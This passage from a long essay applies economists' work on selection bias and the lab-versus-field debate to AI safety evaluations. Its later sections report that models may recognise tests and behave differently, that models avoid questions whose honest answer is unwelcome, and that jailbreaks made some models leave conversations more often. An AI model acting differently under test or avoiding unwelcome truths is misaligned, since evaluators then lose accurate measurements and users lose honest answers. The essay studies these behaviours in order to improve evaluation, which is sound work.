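|---|---|---|---|
| $10, forced | 100% | $2.92 | $2.92 |
| $10 | 38% | $1.17 | $3.11 |
| $11 | 58% | $1.51 | $2.59 |
| $13 | 73% | $2.07 | $2.84 |
| $16 | 90% | $3.21 | $3.58 |
| $20 | 100% | $4.53 | $4.53 |

An extra dollar increased total giving but lowered the average gift among those who played, even though they had more to give. Dictators who stayed anonymous showed the same pattern, with the average gift among players falling from $2.68 to $1.92. The least generous reluctant sharers returned soonest. Those who had given $1.25 or less in the forced game were all playing again by the fourth round. A reluctant sharer who had given $5 was about 33 percentage points less likely to enter than one who had given $1.

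At $20 everybody played, which removed selection, but the dictators gave only 23% of the money, compared with 29% in the forced game. Getting everyone to take part doesn't necessarily restore the behavior found in a forced test, particularly if it takes a large payment.

Charging for entry had the opposite effect. In a further experiment, 54 dictators could divide $10 or leave with $11. Only 12 played, and they gave $3.50 on average, compared with $2.21 when dictators at the same two laboratories had to play. Because so few played, giving averaged only $0.78 across all 54 dictators.

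Twelve people is a small sample, but Lazear and colleagues found the same pattern in data that Broberg, Ellingsen and Johannesson had collected from 119 students in Stockholm. Each student had to divide 100 Swedish kronor, then stated the lowest payment they would accept to leave the game. On average, the students gave away 27 kronor. Their stated prices imply that only 18 of them would have played if leaving paid 100 kronor, and those 18 had given 34 on average. If leaving paid 90, another 26 would have played, and those 26 had given an average of only 13. The people who choose to play can therefore look more or less generous than the whole group does when everyone must play, depending on how much leaving pays.

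### What people are trying to avoid

In all these experiments, a dictator who left also kept the stranger from finding out about the game. Dana and colleagues tested whether dictators left because of this secrecy. They had 40 dictators at Carnegie Mellon University decide how to divide $10, then offered them $9 to leave without the stranger knowing about the game. Eleven accepted, although on money alone nobody should have. A selfish dictator could keep all $10, and a kind one could keep $9 and give the stranger $1.

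Dana and colleagues repeated this with 21 dictators, of whom 9 left. They also ran a private version with 24 others, in which the stranger would receive any gift as an unexplained addition to their pay for other tasks. Only one left. If people were leaving because they disliked dividing money, or because they thought the experimenter wanted them to leave, they should have left the private game about as often. Most of those who left the first version were apparently paying a dollar to avoid disappointing somebody. The groups were small, but chance does not easily explain the gap between 43% and 4%.

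The people who left weren't noticeably more or less generous than those who stayed. In the first study, the correlation between a dictator's planned gift and leaving was 0.10. Those who stayed gave an average of $2.28, close to the average of $2.40 that all 40 dictators had planned to give. But the strangers received only about $1.65 per dictator, because the dictators who left gave nothing.

People also avoid requests outside the laboratory. For *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent fundraisers for two charities to 7,668 households near Chicago. One group of households had no warning, a second found a flyer on the doorknob the day before with the hour of the visit, and a third found a flyer with a box to check if they didn't want the visit. The flyers should lead people who enjoy giving to be at home and people who give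 only under pressure to be out.

About 41% of households without a flyer opened the door. The plain flyer reduced this share by 9%, and the flyer with the box reduced it by 23%. The plain flyer had no clear effect on the share of households that gave, perhaps because it attracted some donors and drove away others. The flyer with the box reduced the share that gave by 28% for a local children's hospital and by 40% for a less familiar charity from another state. Nearly all of the decline was in gifts of $10 or less. Only one household in the study gave by mail or online, which suggests that few people avoided the fundraiser in order to donate more conveniently.

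As in the dictator games, most of the change was in who took part. The estimates imply that between 16% and 19% of households that opened the door gave something, regardless of which flyer they had received, if any. A fundraiser who recorded only conversations at the door would have missed most of the drop in donations.

The effect on giving is less certain than the effect on opening the door. Not every version of the experiment ran in every period, so DellaVigna and colleagues had to adjust for the date and the fundraiser. Without those adjustments, slightly more households gave to the children's hospital with the box than with no flyer (7.9% against 6.8%). After adjustment, the decline in giving is statistically significant at the 5% level for the two charities together but not for either one alone.

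*Avoiding the Ask* (Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman, 2017) reports a similar experiment at a supermarket near Boston. On four days before Christmas, Trachtman and a paid assistant rang bells to collect donations for the Salvation Army at one or both of the main doors. They either stayed silent or asked passersby to "please give today." When the ringers were silent, hardly anyone avoided them. When a ringer at one door spoke, nearly a third of the shoppers who would have used that door went in or out another way. Although fewer shoppers passed the ringers when they spoke, speaking increased the number of givers and the amount they gave by 45% to 69%.

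Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their design. They overlooked a third door, through a recycling area, that some shoppers were using. They recorded 17,622 passages through the doors but had only 16 blocks of time to compare. They initially had no data from days without bell ringers, but later returned to collect them. A separate replication also found that people avoided the spoken request. The added data and the replication make the avoidance fairly convincing, though its exact size is less so.

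### Games in which the selfish leave

In dictator games and fundraising, one person decides whether to give and the other can only receive. Letting people opt out can have different effects when each person's reward depends on what the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Sorting of trustees* (Feess and Kerzenmacher, 2023) reviews several experiments that let people opt out of such games. Orbell and colleagues found in 1984, contrary to their prediction, that defectors were more likely to leave than cooperators. Bohnet and Kübler had people bid for the right to play a version in which cooperating cost less. The bidding produced more cooperation than random assignment, although some people bid to take advantage of the cooperators.

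The evidence is also mixed for public goods games, in which people decide how much to put into a pot that benefits the whole group. Feess and Kerzenmacher cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Guido and colleagues as slight evidence that sorting increases contributions. The result may differ from that in dictator games because a cooperative person who expects others to cooperate can gain by staying in the game, whereas a dictator can only lose money by sharing.

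Feess and Kerzenmacher's own experiment used a trust game with 1,760 people recruited online. One player, the trustor, could keep $0.50 or send it to a trustee. The experimenters tripled any money sent, and the trustee could return as much of the resulting $1.50 as they liked. Trustees first decided how much they would return. They then learned that they could leave the game for a guaranteed $0.50, in which case the trustor would also keep $0.50. A trustee who stayed would get nothing if the trustor didn't send the money, so leaving also avoided risk.

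Half the trustees had no information about how trustors behaved, and 42% of them left. Those who stayed had planned to return more on average than those who left, as one would expect if trustworthy people were more likely to enter voluntarily. But people who planned to return more also tended to expect more trustors to send the money, which made staying look more profitable. Feess and Kerzenmacher removed this difference in expectations by telling the other half what share of trustors had sent the money. In this group 35% left, and those who stayed were no more generous on average than those who left.

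In both groups, Feess and Kerzenmacher found that trustees who planned to return very little and those who planned to return a great deal were more likely to stay than those in between, a pattern the average concealed. Their explanation is that selfish trustees stay to take the money, while very generous ones stay because they value giving it back. For someone in the middle, leaving with $0.50 each is an acceptable compromise. In the informed group, the fitted probability of staying is lowest at a return of about $0.58 and almost as low at $0.75, an even split. The generous trustees who were especially likely to stay were therefore those who planned to return well over half.

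The effect at the selfish end was modest. Among informed trustees, 31% of those who planned to return nothing left, compared with 35% overall. Among uninformed trustees, the figures were 43% and 42%. Still, the result is a reason not to check only the average for selection bias. Entry can have almost no covariance with the amount returned and still covary with extreme behavior, and safety evaluators usually care more about the extremes.

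### When exit lowers measured generosity

If everyone who stays gives what they would have given without the exit, a free exit can't increase total giving. People who leave give nothing, so the total falls by whatever they would have given. It falls a lot when many reluctant sharers can leave unnoticed, as in Lazear and colleagues' first experiment, and not at all when only nonsharers leave. It hardly changes when people have little reason to leave, as with the silent bell ringers and Dana and colleagues' private game.

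The average among those who stay falls only if the people who leave would have given more than those who stay. In Pittsburgh, a free exit removed most of the nonsharers along with the reluctant sharers, so the average among players didn't fall. An extra dollar for playing brought back nonsharers and the least generous reluctant sharers, but many of the more generous reluctant sharers stayed out, and the average dropped below its level in the forced game.

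The option to leave can also change how people behave while they stay. Feess and Kerzenmacher describe an experiment by Nosenzo and Tufano in which pairs of people contributed to a public good. Letting people choose beforehand whether to take part made no difference to contributions, but contributions were highest when people could leave after seeing what their partner had contributed. People who gave too little then risked losing their partner. Reweighting the results of a forced game could not have predicted this increase, because players in a forced game cannot leave.

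## The economists' dispute over generalizing from the laboratory

Laboratories differ from ordinary life in several ways besides taking away the option to leave. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (2007), Levitt and List argued that these differences tend to make people look more generous in the laboratory than they are in most markets. The article, whose coauthor List later derived the formula for selection bias, set off a long debate about how far experimental results hold elsewhere. Much of that debate depends on the distinction between measuring how common or large something is and finding out what increases it. The same distinction matters for AI evaluations.

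### Morality, money and an audience

Levitt and List assume that a person choosing an action *a* cares about both money and doing the right thing:

U(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) = M(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + W(*a*, *v*)

W is the satisfaction from wealth, which depends on the action and the stakes, *v*. M is the moral satisfaction or discomfort, which also depends on how strongly social norms oppose the action, *n*, and how closely others are watching, *s*. When someone chooses between a stock fund and a bond fund, M doesn't affect the choice, and they choose based on money alone. When the most profitable action seems wrong, they give up some profit to avoid it, and more if the norm is stronger or others are watching more closely. This would explain why travelers tip in restaurants they will never visit again, and why they probably tip more when dining with a client.

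Suppose a dictator with $10 gets a satisfaction of 10 − *g* from the money left after a gift of *g*, and 2*s*√*g* from having given it, where *s* is larger when more people are watching. Total satisfaction is highest when *g* = *s*², so the same person gives $1 when *s* is 1 and $4 when *s* is 2. An economist who saw only the $4 gift would greatly overestimate what this person gives when fewer people are watching.

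The article names five influences on behavior that can differ between the laboratory and the outside world: moral considerations, scrutiny, context, self-selection and stakes. For scrutiny, it cites a dictator game in which 22 of 48 dictators (46%) gave at least $3 out of $10. When the experimenters arranged the game so that even they couldn't tell who had given what, only 12 of 77 (16%) gave that much. Levitt and List acknowledge that other studies cast doubt on this result.

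Experimenters control only part of the context. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma varies widely with whether the instructions call it the "Community" or the "Wall Street" game. In a study of 15 small societies, the Orma saw that a public goods game resembled the *harambee*, their custom of collecting contributions for a road or a school, and gave generously. Participants may also play a one-time game as if they might meet the other player again, because most dealings in life are repeated. The experimenter would then mistake concern about reputation for kindness.

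The evidence on stakes is mixed. In one dictator experiment, raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40% to 20%, but another found no noticeable difference between $10 and $40. On self-selection, Levitt and List suspect that people who volunteer for experiments are unusually cooperative and keen on approval, while markets attract people who care more about profit. Generosity measured in the laboratory would then be an upper limit on generosity in markets. They acknowledge that the bias can also run the other way, since the clergy may be more generous than students, and parents may behave better in front of their children than in front of an experimenter.

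Their main example is List's own study of sports-card dealers. In a gift exchange game, a buyer offers a price and the seller then chooses the quality, which costs the seller more the better it is. Dealers who played this game in a laboratory gave better quality to buyers who offered more, both with abstract goods and with real baseball cards. List then sent buyers with instructions on what to offer to a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. These dealers gave high quality only when their reputation was at risk. When they thought a buyer couldn't have the card graded or was unlikely to return, the price had little relation to the quality.

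Benz and Meier measured a similar gap in Switzerland. The University of Zurich asks its students to give to two social funds, and Benz and Meier gave some of these students money in a laboratory that they could donate to the same funds. Students who had never given to the funds donated 60% of the laboratory money, according to Levitt and List (a later account of the published version gives 75%). Those who gave nothing in the two years after the experiment had donated more than half of the laboratory money. Scrutiny may not explain all of this, because people may be more willing to give away money that an experimenter has just handed them. Students who gave more in the laboratory also tended to give more outside it, so the experiment was better at ranking people than at measuring how much they gave.

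### The case for the laboratory

Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, deny that field results are more informative in general. They write an outcome as a function of everything that affects it:

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N)

Y might be a worker's effort and X₁ the wage. The other causes include the worker's personality, the number of competing firms and whether anybody is watching. The effect of a raise generally depends on all of these. It is the same everywhere only if the other causes enter separately:

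Y = φ(X₁) + g(X₂, …, X_N)

Even then, a raise from $10 to $11 has the same effect as one from $20 to $21 only if φ is a straight line. Experiments on students and on card dealers therefore measure the effect under different conditions. Nurses work under a third set of conditions, and it isn't obvious which experiment is the better guide to them. If the effect were the same everywhere, a laboratory experiment would measure it just as well.

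Falk and Heckman think the laboratory's advantage is control. In a real company, well-paid employees might work harder because they are grateful, because the higher pay attracts better workers, or because they hope to keep their jobs. An experimenter can remove the explanations other than gratitude one at a time. In many such experiments, people who were paid more worked harder even though they had nothing to gain from it.

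They also point out that experimenters can test most objections to laboratory experiments in the laboratory itself. When experimenters raised the stakes in a gift exchange game to three months' income, people still repaid generosity, and few everyday decisions involve that much money. Experimenters can also vary who is watching, and people outside the laboratory are often watched too. Field experiments still have selection problems, because participants may drop out or ignore the treatment.

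The economist Colin Camerer wrote a detailed reply to Levitt and List, which Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) discuss in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*. He distinguishes the policy view, that an experiment should forecast what will happen in a particular place, from the science view, that it should reveal general principles. He argues that on the science view, it is irrelevant whether a result matches a particular field setting. He also argues that nearly every feature that might limit how far a laboratory result generalizes is optional. An experimenter can recruit professionals, raise the stakes or use familiar goods. Only the participants' knowledge that they are being observed is hard to remove, because American rules on human subjects require it.

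Camerer's boldest claim is that no replicated evidence shows laboratory and field results differing when experimenters have deliberately matched the two settings closely. A study of recreational fishermen gives him some support. The fishermen hardly cooperated in a fishing version of a public goods game, although people usually cooperate in the laboratory version. But when the experimenters kept the game the same, they got nearly the same results in the laboratory and at the pond, so the difference came from the task.

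Kessler and Vesterlund think that both sides focused too much on the size of effects. Most laboratory experiments aim to find an effect's direction, which holds in more settings than its size does. For the direction to hold, raising X₁ in Falk and Heckman's function must move Y the same way throughout X₁'s range, whatever the values of the other causes. Their example is the "winner's curse", in which the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. In experiments with students, sellers earned more when there were more bidders and less when everyone received public information about the item's value. Oil executives might overbid by a different amount, but Kessler and Vesterlund expect each effect to have the same direction as it did with students. They quote Levitt and List as agreeing that directions are likely to carry over even where magnitudes are not.

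### Experiments that people don't know about

Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, answer these replies by arguing for natural field experiments. In these experiments, the researcher randomly varies something people encounter in their normal business, without their knowing that they are being studied. Conversable Economist's blog post *The Generalizability Problem* (2026) gives examples such as a government office testing different reminder letters and a retailer testing different labels. The results describe everyone who would have been there anyway, since no one has to volunteer, and people don't change their behavior for the researcher because they don't know about the study.

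Their reply to Falk and Heckman is that a researcher who trusts only small extrapolations should prefer field results. Suppose a study finds how a higher sales tax affects revenue in a city with an average income of $35,000. If the effect changes smoothly with income, the result should be roughly right for a city with an average of $35,100, even if the causes interact. Small extrapolations from a field study can therefore reach other natural settings, but those from a laboratory reach only other artificial ones. A researcher willing to extrapolate a long way has no general reason to prefer field results. The argument is also weaker when the field setting is very different from the target setting, as a card show is from a hospital.

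Al-Ubaydli and List also defend the card-dealer study against Camerer's reanalysis of its data. Camerer focused on the conditions he considered most comparable between the laboratory and the show, and some statistically significant differences became only marginally significant. Al-Ubaydli and List reply that he left out hundreds of observations, including those from before anyone had announced a grading service, when dealers gave no better cards for higher offers. Both sides accept that dealers supplied much lower-quality cards at the show than in the laboratory for the same prices.

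They also disagree about how to treat effects that fade. In an experiment by Gneezy and List, an unexpected gift made workers more productive at first, but the effect had disappeared by the fourth hour. Camerer counts the first hour's result as a success for the laboratory, where sessions rarely last more than an hour. Al-Ubaydli and List answer that economists had used the laboratory result to explain unemployment, which depends on how people work over much longer periods.

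A laboratory experiment can get even the direction of an effect wrong if it leaves out what people would otherwise be doing. Experiments often found that violent films made viewers more aggressive. Dahl and DellaVigna pointed out that people in a cinema also spend a few hours there when they could have been violent elsewhere, and found that this second effect was larger. The experiments may have been right about how the films affect viewers, but they couldn't show how a film's release affects violence, because all the participants were in a laboratory whether or not they watched a violent film.

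More realistic tests aren't always better at measuring how often something happens. List studied sellers in open-air markets who agreed among themselves to fix prices and could then cheat by selling for less. He had data on 17 of them both in the market, where they didn't know about the study, and in more controlled experiments, where they knew they were being studied. The experiments with realistic details were best at predicting which sellers would cheat in the market. But sellers cheated less in those experiments than in the market, and the overall cheating rate in the market was closest to that in a plain laboratory game with neutral wording. With so few sellers, this is only suggestive, and the plain game may have come close by luck.

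### Are volunteers different?

One part of Levitt and List's argument is easy to test, because researchers can measure a whole group of students and then see who turns up for an experiment. Slonim, Wang and colleagues did this in *Opting-in* (2013) and found that the participants had lower incomes, worked fewer hours and volunteered more often for other things. According to Al-Ubaydli and List, the study began with 892 economics students in tutorials, 96% of whom completed a survey and some short experiments. The students then received a flyer for a laboratory session one to two weeks later. The study's estimates imply that if a population were split evenly on income, leisure, intellectual interest or volunteering, the half more likely to attend would outnumber the other half among participants by more than two to one.

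Studies that compared choices in experimental games found much smaller differences. Cleave, Nikiforakis and Slonim (2013), in *Is there selection bias in laboratory experiments?*, had 1,173 students play a trust game and choose between lotteries in class, and separately invited all of them to a laboratory. Those who came had made much the same choices in class as the whole group. Falk, Meier and Zehnder used real donations instead, in *Do Lab Experiments Misrepresent Social Preferences?* (2013), and found that more generous students were no more likely to take part in experiments. When they compared students with the general public in a trust game, the public repaid significantly more, which is the opposite of what one would expect if student volunteers were unusually generous.

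A later study, *Selection into Experiments*, found that students with higher cognitive skills were more likely to take part. It found little sign of selection by patience, attitude to risk or trust, and its evidence on altruism was inconclusive. Mentioning payment in the invitation raised participation by half without changing the kind of student who came.

These findings are compatible. The students who came to Slonim and colleagues' session had more free time, which could badly distort a study of how much people want to work but might hardly affect a trust game. So far, volunteer bias looks like a weaker objection to laboratory measurements of generosity than scrutiny does. But most of these comparisons are between students, so they are weak evidence about how other groups select themselves.

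### Which parts apply to AI models

By 2026, List was defending laboratories against economists who had come to regard field experiments as simply better. List (2026), in *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments*, divides the gap between a laboratory result and the effect in an ordinary market into four parts:

gap = Δ_S + Δ_E + Δ_A + Δ_P

Errors in generalizing from the laboratory come from studying a different population (S), from an artificial environment (E), from people's awareness of the study (A) and from their decision to participate (P). A natural field experiment removes all four sources of error for the market where it takes place, but a result for a retailer's Atlanta customers in 2026 may still be wrong for its Phoenix customers in 2030.

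List thinks laboratory experiments remain necessary because participants in them can't influence one another, receive the treatment they were assigned, and rarely drop out before the experimenter records the result. In a natural field experiment, customers can compare prices with one another and recipients can leave letters unopened. List also warns that participants may not understand an artificial situation as the experimenter intended. Professional bidders avoided the winner's curse in the kind of auction they knew, but not in an unfamiliar laboratory format.

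We can use the same four parts to compare an AI test with real use. The participation part is zero because a model doesn't choose whether to join a test, so the studies of student volunteers have no direct counterpart. (A model that refuses a task during a test is selecting among situations, not choosing whether to participate.) The population part can also be zero if the evaluator tests the same model that people will use, with the same instructions. List had 17 sellers whom he could observe in both settings, whereas an AI evaluator can run the same model thousands of times in each.

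Subjects' awareness of being in an experiment closely resembles evaluation awareness in AI models, but the economists' remedy and predictions don't transfer as easily. Dealers at a card show had no reason to suspect an experiment, whereas a model may recognize an unannounced test. List's economic model also assumes that awareness makes people give more weight to morality, so the direction of the error is known in advance. That assumption isn't safe for AI models, which may behave either better or worse when they recognize a test. Real stakes are also harder to create, because an experimenter can pay a student real money but can only describe the stakes to a model in a simulated company.

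All of the environment part remains, including the selection of tasks. Suppose Y is the rate at which a model deletes files without permission and X₁ is deadline pressure. The other causes might include whether a backup exists, how clear the instructions were and how much the user has already checked. The evaluator sets all of these in a test, but in use they depend on which users bring which tasks to the model.

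Kessler and Vesterlund's defense of laboratory results therefore applies better to a finding about an effect, such as that deadlines make a model delete more files, than to an estimate of how often the model deletes files in deployment. Evaluators who report that a model fails in 30% of scenarios face much the same problem as economists who report that dictators give away 20% of their money. In one experiment that List cites, more than 95% of dictators gave nothing when they had earned the money themselves and were fully anonymous.

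A developer could run something close to a natural field experiment by randomly varying one line of a model's instructions across ordinary conversations, where users have selected the tasks in the usual way. The users wouldn't know about the experiment, which is the most common objection to this method in economics. List has answered that companies and governments constantly impose untested changes on people, and that it is better to measure the effects. This is fairly persuasive for a wording change that might make a model flatter people slightly less. It would hardly justify breaking a safe tool in a customer's live system to see whether the model picks a harmful one.

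## Experiments that let AI models choose a task or leave

Most AI tests resemble the forced version of the dictator game, where the participant can't opt out. A few researchers have let models pick between tasks, leave conversations or spend time as they like. Models given these options do choose selectively, and they often make similar choices. It is less clear how much this matters in use, because an ordinary chatbot has few ways to avoid a task.

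### Choosing between two tasks

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models from ten companies pairs of tasks and required each model to pick one and do it. They use "preference" to mean only a stable disposition to choose one kind of task over another, and they take no position on whether models have experiences. This definition is enough for studying selection, which doesn't depend on why a model passes over a task.

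The first experiment offered a short and a long version of the same task, such as converting 20 temperatures or 40. Three of the tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, writing numbers as Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from the website Quora and 20 were "leisure" questions. For these, Wang and colleagues let the models write about any topic they chose, then had a language model invent questions that such essays might answer. The third experiment used jobs from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations. The software stopped each model a couple of hundred words into the job it had picked, but the models weren't told this before choosing.

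Wang and colleagues turned the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which works like the Elo system for rating chess players. Each option gets a score, *S*, and the chance of picking option A over option B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*S*_A − *S*_B + α)/400))

When A comes first in the prompt, α is the bonus it gets for that position. Ignoring α, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being picked. The most-liked and least-liked categories of question were typically more than 600 points apart, so a model would pick the most-liked category over the least-liked about 97% of the time.

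For the same amount of output, models usually picked the short version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative. This gap tended to be larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the gap correlated at 0.83 with a general index of capability. Among the nine that answered without reasoning, the correlation was 0.58, which could be due to chance in so small a group.

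The models largely agreed on which categories of questions they preferred, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models' rankings. Nearly all put leisure questions first, followed by explaining concepts and troubleshooting, and all 20 tended to avoid recommending products and making ethical judgments. They agreed less about jobs (0.53), though they generally favored professional, scientific and technical work and avoided real estate. Several models choosing freely from the same set of tasks might therefore leave mostly the same ones undone.

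The preference for leisure questions is harder to interpret than the others because a language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the rest. The models generally preferred well-written questions. Wang and colleagues told the question-writing model to imitate the messy style of real Quora users, but some difference in style may have remained.

### Questions with unwelcome answers

Wang and colleagues also estimated how 15 features of a question affected its chance of being picked, using 514 questions and each model's own labels for them. The table shows four of these features. The last column gives the chance that a model would pick a question with a high level of the feature over an otherwise equal question with the lowest level.

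| Feature | Effect on score | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| An answer could do harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| The question is explicitly obscene | −463 | 7% |

All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. They argue that training has stopped models from praising users effusively, but that the underlying tendency remains as a reluctance to deliver bad news.

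A forced honesty test would miss this avoidance, because it gives the model the awkward question and scores only the answer. Suppose a model answers awkward questions, where the honest answer is unwelcome, honestly 90% of the time when it has to answer them. In a shared inbox, each awkward question sits beside an otherwise equal ordinary one, and the model answers only one of the two. Of 1,000 people with awkward questions, about 140 get an answer and 126, or 13%, get an honest one. The test's 90% is still correct for the questions the model answers, but it doesn't measure how many people get no answer. The avoidance also reduces the number of dishonest answers, from the 100 there would be if the model answered everyone to 14.

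Wang and colleagues measured which questions models picked, not how honestly they answered. A model that passed over an awkward question gave a full answer to a different one, so the experiment doesn't show that models stay silent when the truth is unwelcome. A model given only the awkward question might answer it frankly.

The size of the effect also depends on which models label the questions. The 20 models agreed only moderately about which honest answers would be unwelcome (0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Across all features, scores based on a model's own labels correlated at 0.64 with scores based on the most common label, and the two differed most for obscene questions and unwelcome truths. Wang and colleagues think this strengthens their finding, because a model avoids the questions it considers uncomfortable even if other models disagree. But whatever leads a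 model to avoid a question might also lead it to label that question uncomfortable, which would exaggerate the effect. The models avoided unwelcome truths under both sets of labels, so the direction of the effect is more certain than the figure of 310.

### No option to decline both

Models in these experiments have to choose a task, so one that would gladly do both tasks can produce the same results as one that would rather do neither. The scores don't separate these cases either, because adding 100 points to every task's score leaves every predicted choice unchanged. They can show that a model prefers troubleshooting to ethical judgments, but not what share of either kind of task it would turn down if it could.

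Some models' choices also depended more on the order of the options than on their content. On the GDPval jobs, Llama 3.3 70B favored the first job by 964 points, so it would pick the first of two equally attractive jobs 99.6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored the second job by 639 points. The bias averaged 417 points for models that answered without reasoning and 101 for the others. Wang and colleagues randomized the order and removed the bias from the scores, which is right for measuring preferences. But if such a model picked its own work from a list, the order of the list would largely determine which work it did.

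Applying List's covariance formula requires knowing the chance that each situation reaches the model and the model's failure rate in it. Wang and colleagues measured something close to the first, but they didn't measure how well the models did the tasks they avoided. Their results therefore also can't show whether forced tests give failure rates that are too high or too low. Models might avoid tedious work because they do it badly, or they might do it well when they have to.

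*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) shows why it matters to measure performance both on the tasks a player chooses and on the full set of tasks. Five models and 175 people played a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, they picked one of six potions to attempt and guessed its recipe. They then took a surprise test that required them to attempt every potion four times. A player who learned one recipe early and kept repeating it would score nearly 100% on the potions it chose, but only about 17% on the test, apart from lucky guesses.

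Most of the models either settled on a single solution or performed surprisingly poorly, while people explored more gradually and varied more from one another. The forced test better measures what a player has learned, while the score on chosen potions better predicts how often that player will fail if it keeps choosing for itself.

### AI models in the dictator game

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight AI models play the dictator game, but without the option to leave that changed people's behavior so much. The models divided sums such as $10 under ten neutral wordings of the instructions, each repeated ten times. Most models usually split the money evenly, whereas people give away about 28% on average. When models departed from an even split, they tended to give away more than half.

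Not every experiment finds such generosity. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2026) compares ten models with people at different stakes. Four models were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less generous, and whether the other four were more generous depended on the stakes. Small changes in wording can also affect how much a model gives. In Einwiller and colleagues' experiment, Gemini gave away far more when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin".

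Some models have, in effect, opted out by not giving a clear answer. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024), a review, describes an early version of the game by Brookins and Debacker in which about 28% of a model's responses were unclear. If the model split the money evenly whenever it did answer, its average gift would be 50% of the money when we leave out the unclear responses, but 36% when we count them as giving nothing, as Lazear and colleagues did with people who left. Einwiller and colleagues filtered out refusals before calculating their results, so their figures describe only the responses in which the model played.

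No published version seems to let a model take the money and leave without the recipient finding out. So if a model splits the money evenly in the forced game, we can't tell whether it is like the reluctant sharers, who would have left if they could. It's also unclear what a model gains by keeping ten imaginary dollars. Letting a model leave an unpleasant task may be a better test than letting it avoid a payment, because the model then actually avoids something.

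### Leaving a conversation

In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) offered models a way to leave a conversation. They call leaving this way a "bail", as distinct from refusing a request but continuing to talk. They tried three methods: calling a software tool, writing a set phrase, and answering a question, inserted after each of the model's replies, about whether it wanted to continue. The researchers removed the inserted question and its answer before the conversation went on.

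Ensign and colleagues estimated how often models would leave real conversations, using chats from ShareGPT, a collection that people had chosen to post online, and WildChat, which researchers also use to forecast how models will behave in use. They had three fairly small models take over at each user message, given the conversation so far. If a model left at any of these points, they counted the whole conversation as one it would have left. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model and the method.

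Ensign and colleagues think these rates are too high, partly because the inserted question sometimes confused the models. When a user had been asking for translations, for instance, a model might treat the question as the next text to translate. About 22% of the apparent bails they checked from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, were mistakes like this.

The other problem is that a different model had written the earlier replies in each conversation. ShareGPT and WildChat record people talking to ChatGPT or the models behind it, and the conversations might have gone differently if the model under test had written the replies. To measure the effect, Ensign and colleagues took single requests, had GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 reply, and then asked another model whether it wanted to leave. Models left up to four times as often as they did after their own replies. A model that would leave 2% of its own conversations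 might therefore leave 8% of those begun by another model.

The researchers don't have a good explanation for why replies from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo led other models to leave conversations. GPT-4 often gave the same stock refusal, and other models frequently left after seeing it, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's varied replies had a similar effect. The other models can't simply have been imitating the two GPT models, which rarely left conversations themselves.

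After both corrections, the estimated range is 0.06% to 7%. This estimate is rough because the fourfold figure is the largest increase found, and it comes from single requests, mostly harmful ones, and from only one of the three ways of leaving. The effect in a long, harmless conversation could be smaller or larger.

The estimate also depends on whose conversations the collections contain. Among the WildChat conversations that models left, 728 were about fish dying from flatulence, and Ensign and colleagues think a single user probably wrote them all. WildChat's offer of free access to a chatbot in exchange for transcripts may have attracted people with unusual requests.

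Another weakness is that choosing to leave had no effect on the current conversation, and the instructions told models so. One model ignored this, called the exit tool 13 times, concluded that it wasn't working and wrote the story the user had asked for. Another noted in its reasoning that the question was just a check. The dictators in Lazear and colleagues' experiments could leave, so their choices are better evidence of how someone would actually behave than a model's answer to a question with no consequences.

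### Leaving without refusing

Counting refusals would miss some of this selection, because models sometimes leave a conversation without refusing a request. Ensign and colleagues estimate that this happened in 0% to 13% of the real conversations. Models left when users insulted them, asked them to switch between several roles or brought up something disgusting. Qwen2.5-7B also left after users correctly pointed out its mistakes, saying that it no longer trusted itself to give accurate information. If a deployed model did this, the conversations that continued would disproportionately be ones in which nobody had caught it in an error.

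The 13% figure may be too high. A model that leaves by calling a tool often writes nothing else, which leaves no reply to classify as a refusal or an answer. For two of the three methods, Ensign and colleagues therefore estimated how often models bail without refusing by multiplying the chance of bailing by the chance of not refusing when no exit was available. This treats the two as independent for any given prompt. Suppose a model refuses a prompt half the time and bails half the time, always on the same occasions. It never bails without refusing, but the calculation gives 25%.

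Refusing and leaving can also change in opposite directions. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, reduced refusals on the researchers' own test prompts but tended to increase bails. With some jailbreaks, two Qwen models bailed without refusing up to 34% of the time, compared with 2% or less without jailbreaks. Ensign and colleagues also tested versions of one model that other developers had altered to stop it refusing. With some ways of leaving, the rate of bails without refusals rose from 3% to as much as 31%, but with the inserted question, two of the three altered versions bailed less than the original. A model trained to refuse less may therefore leave more often if it has a way to do so.

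### Free time and rooms with a price

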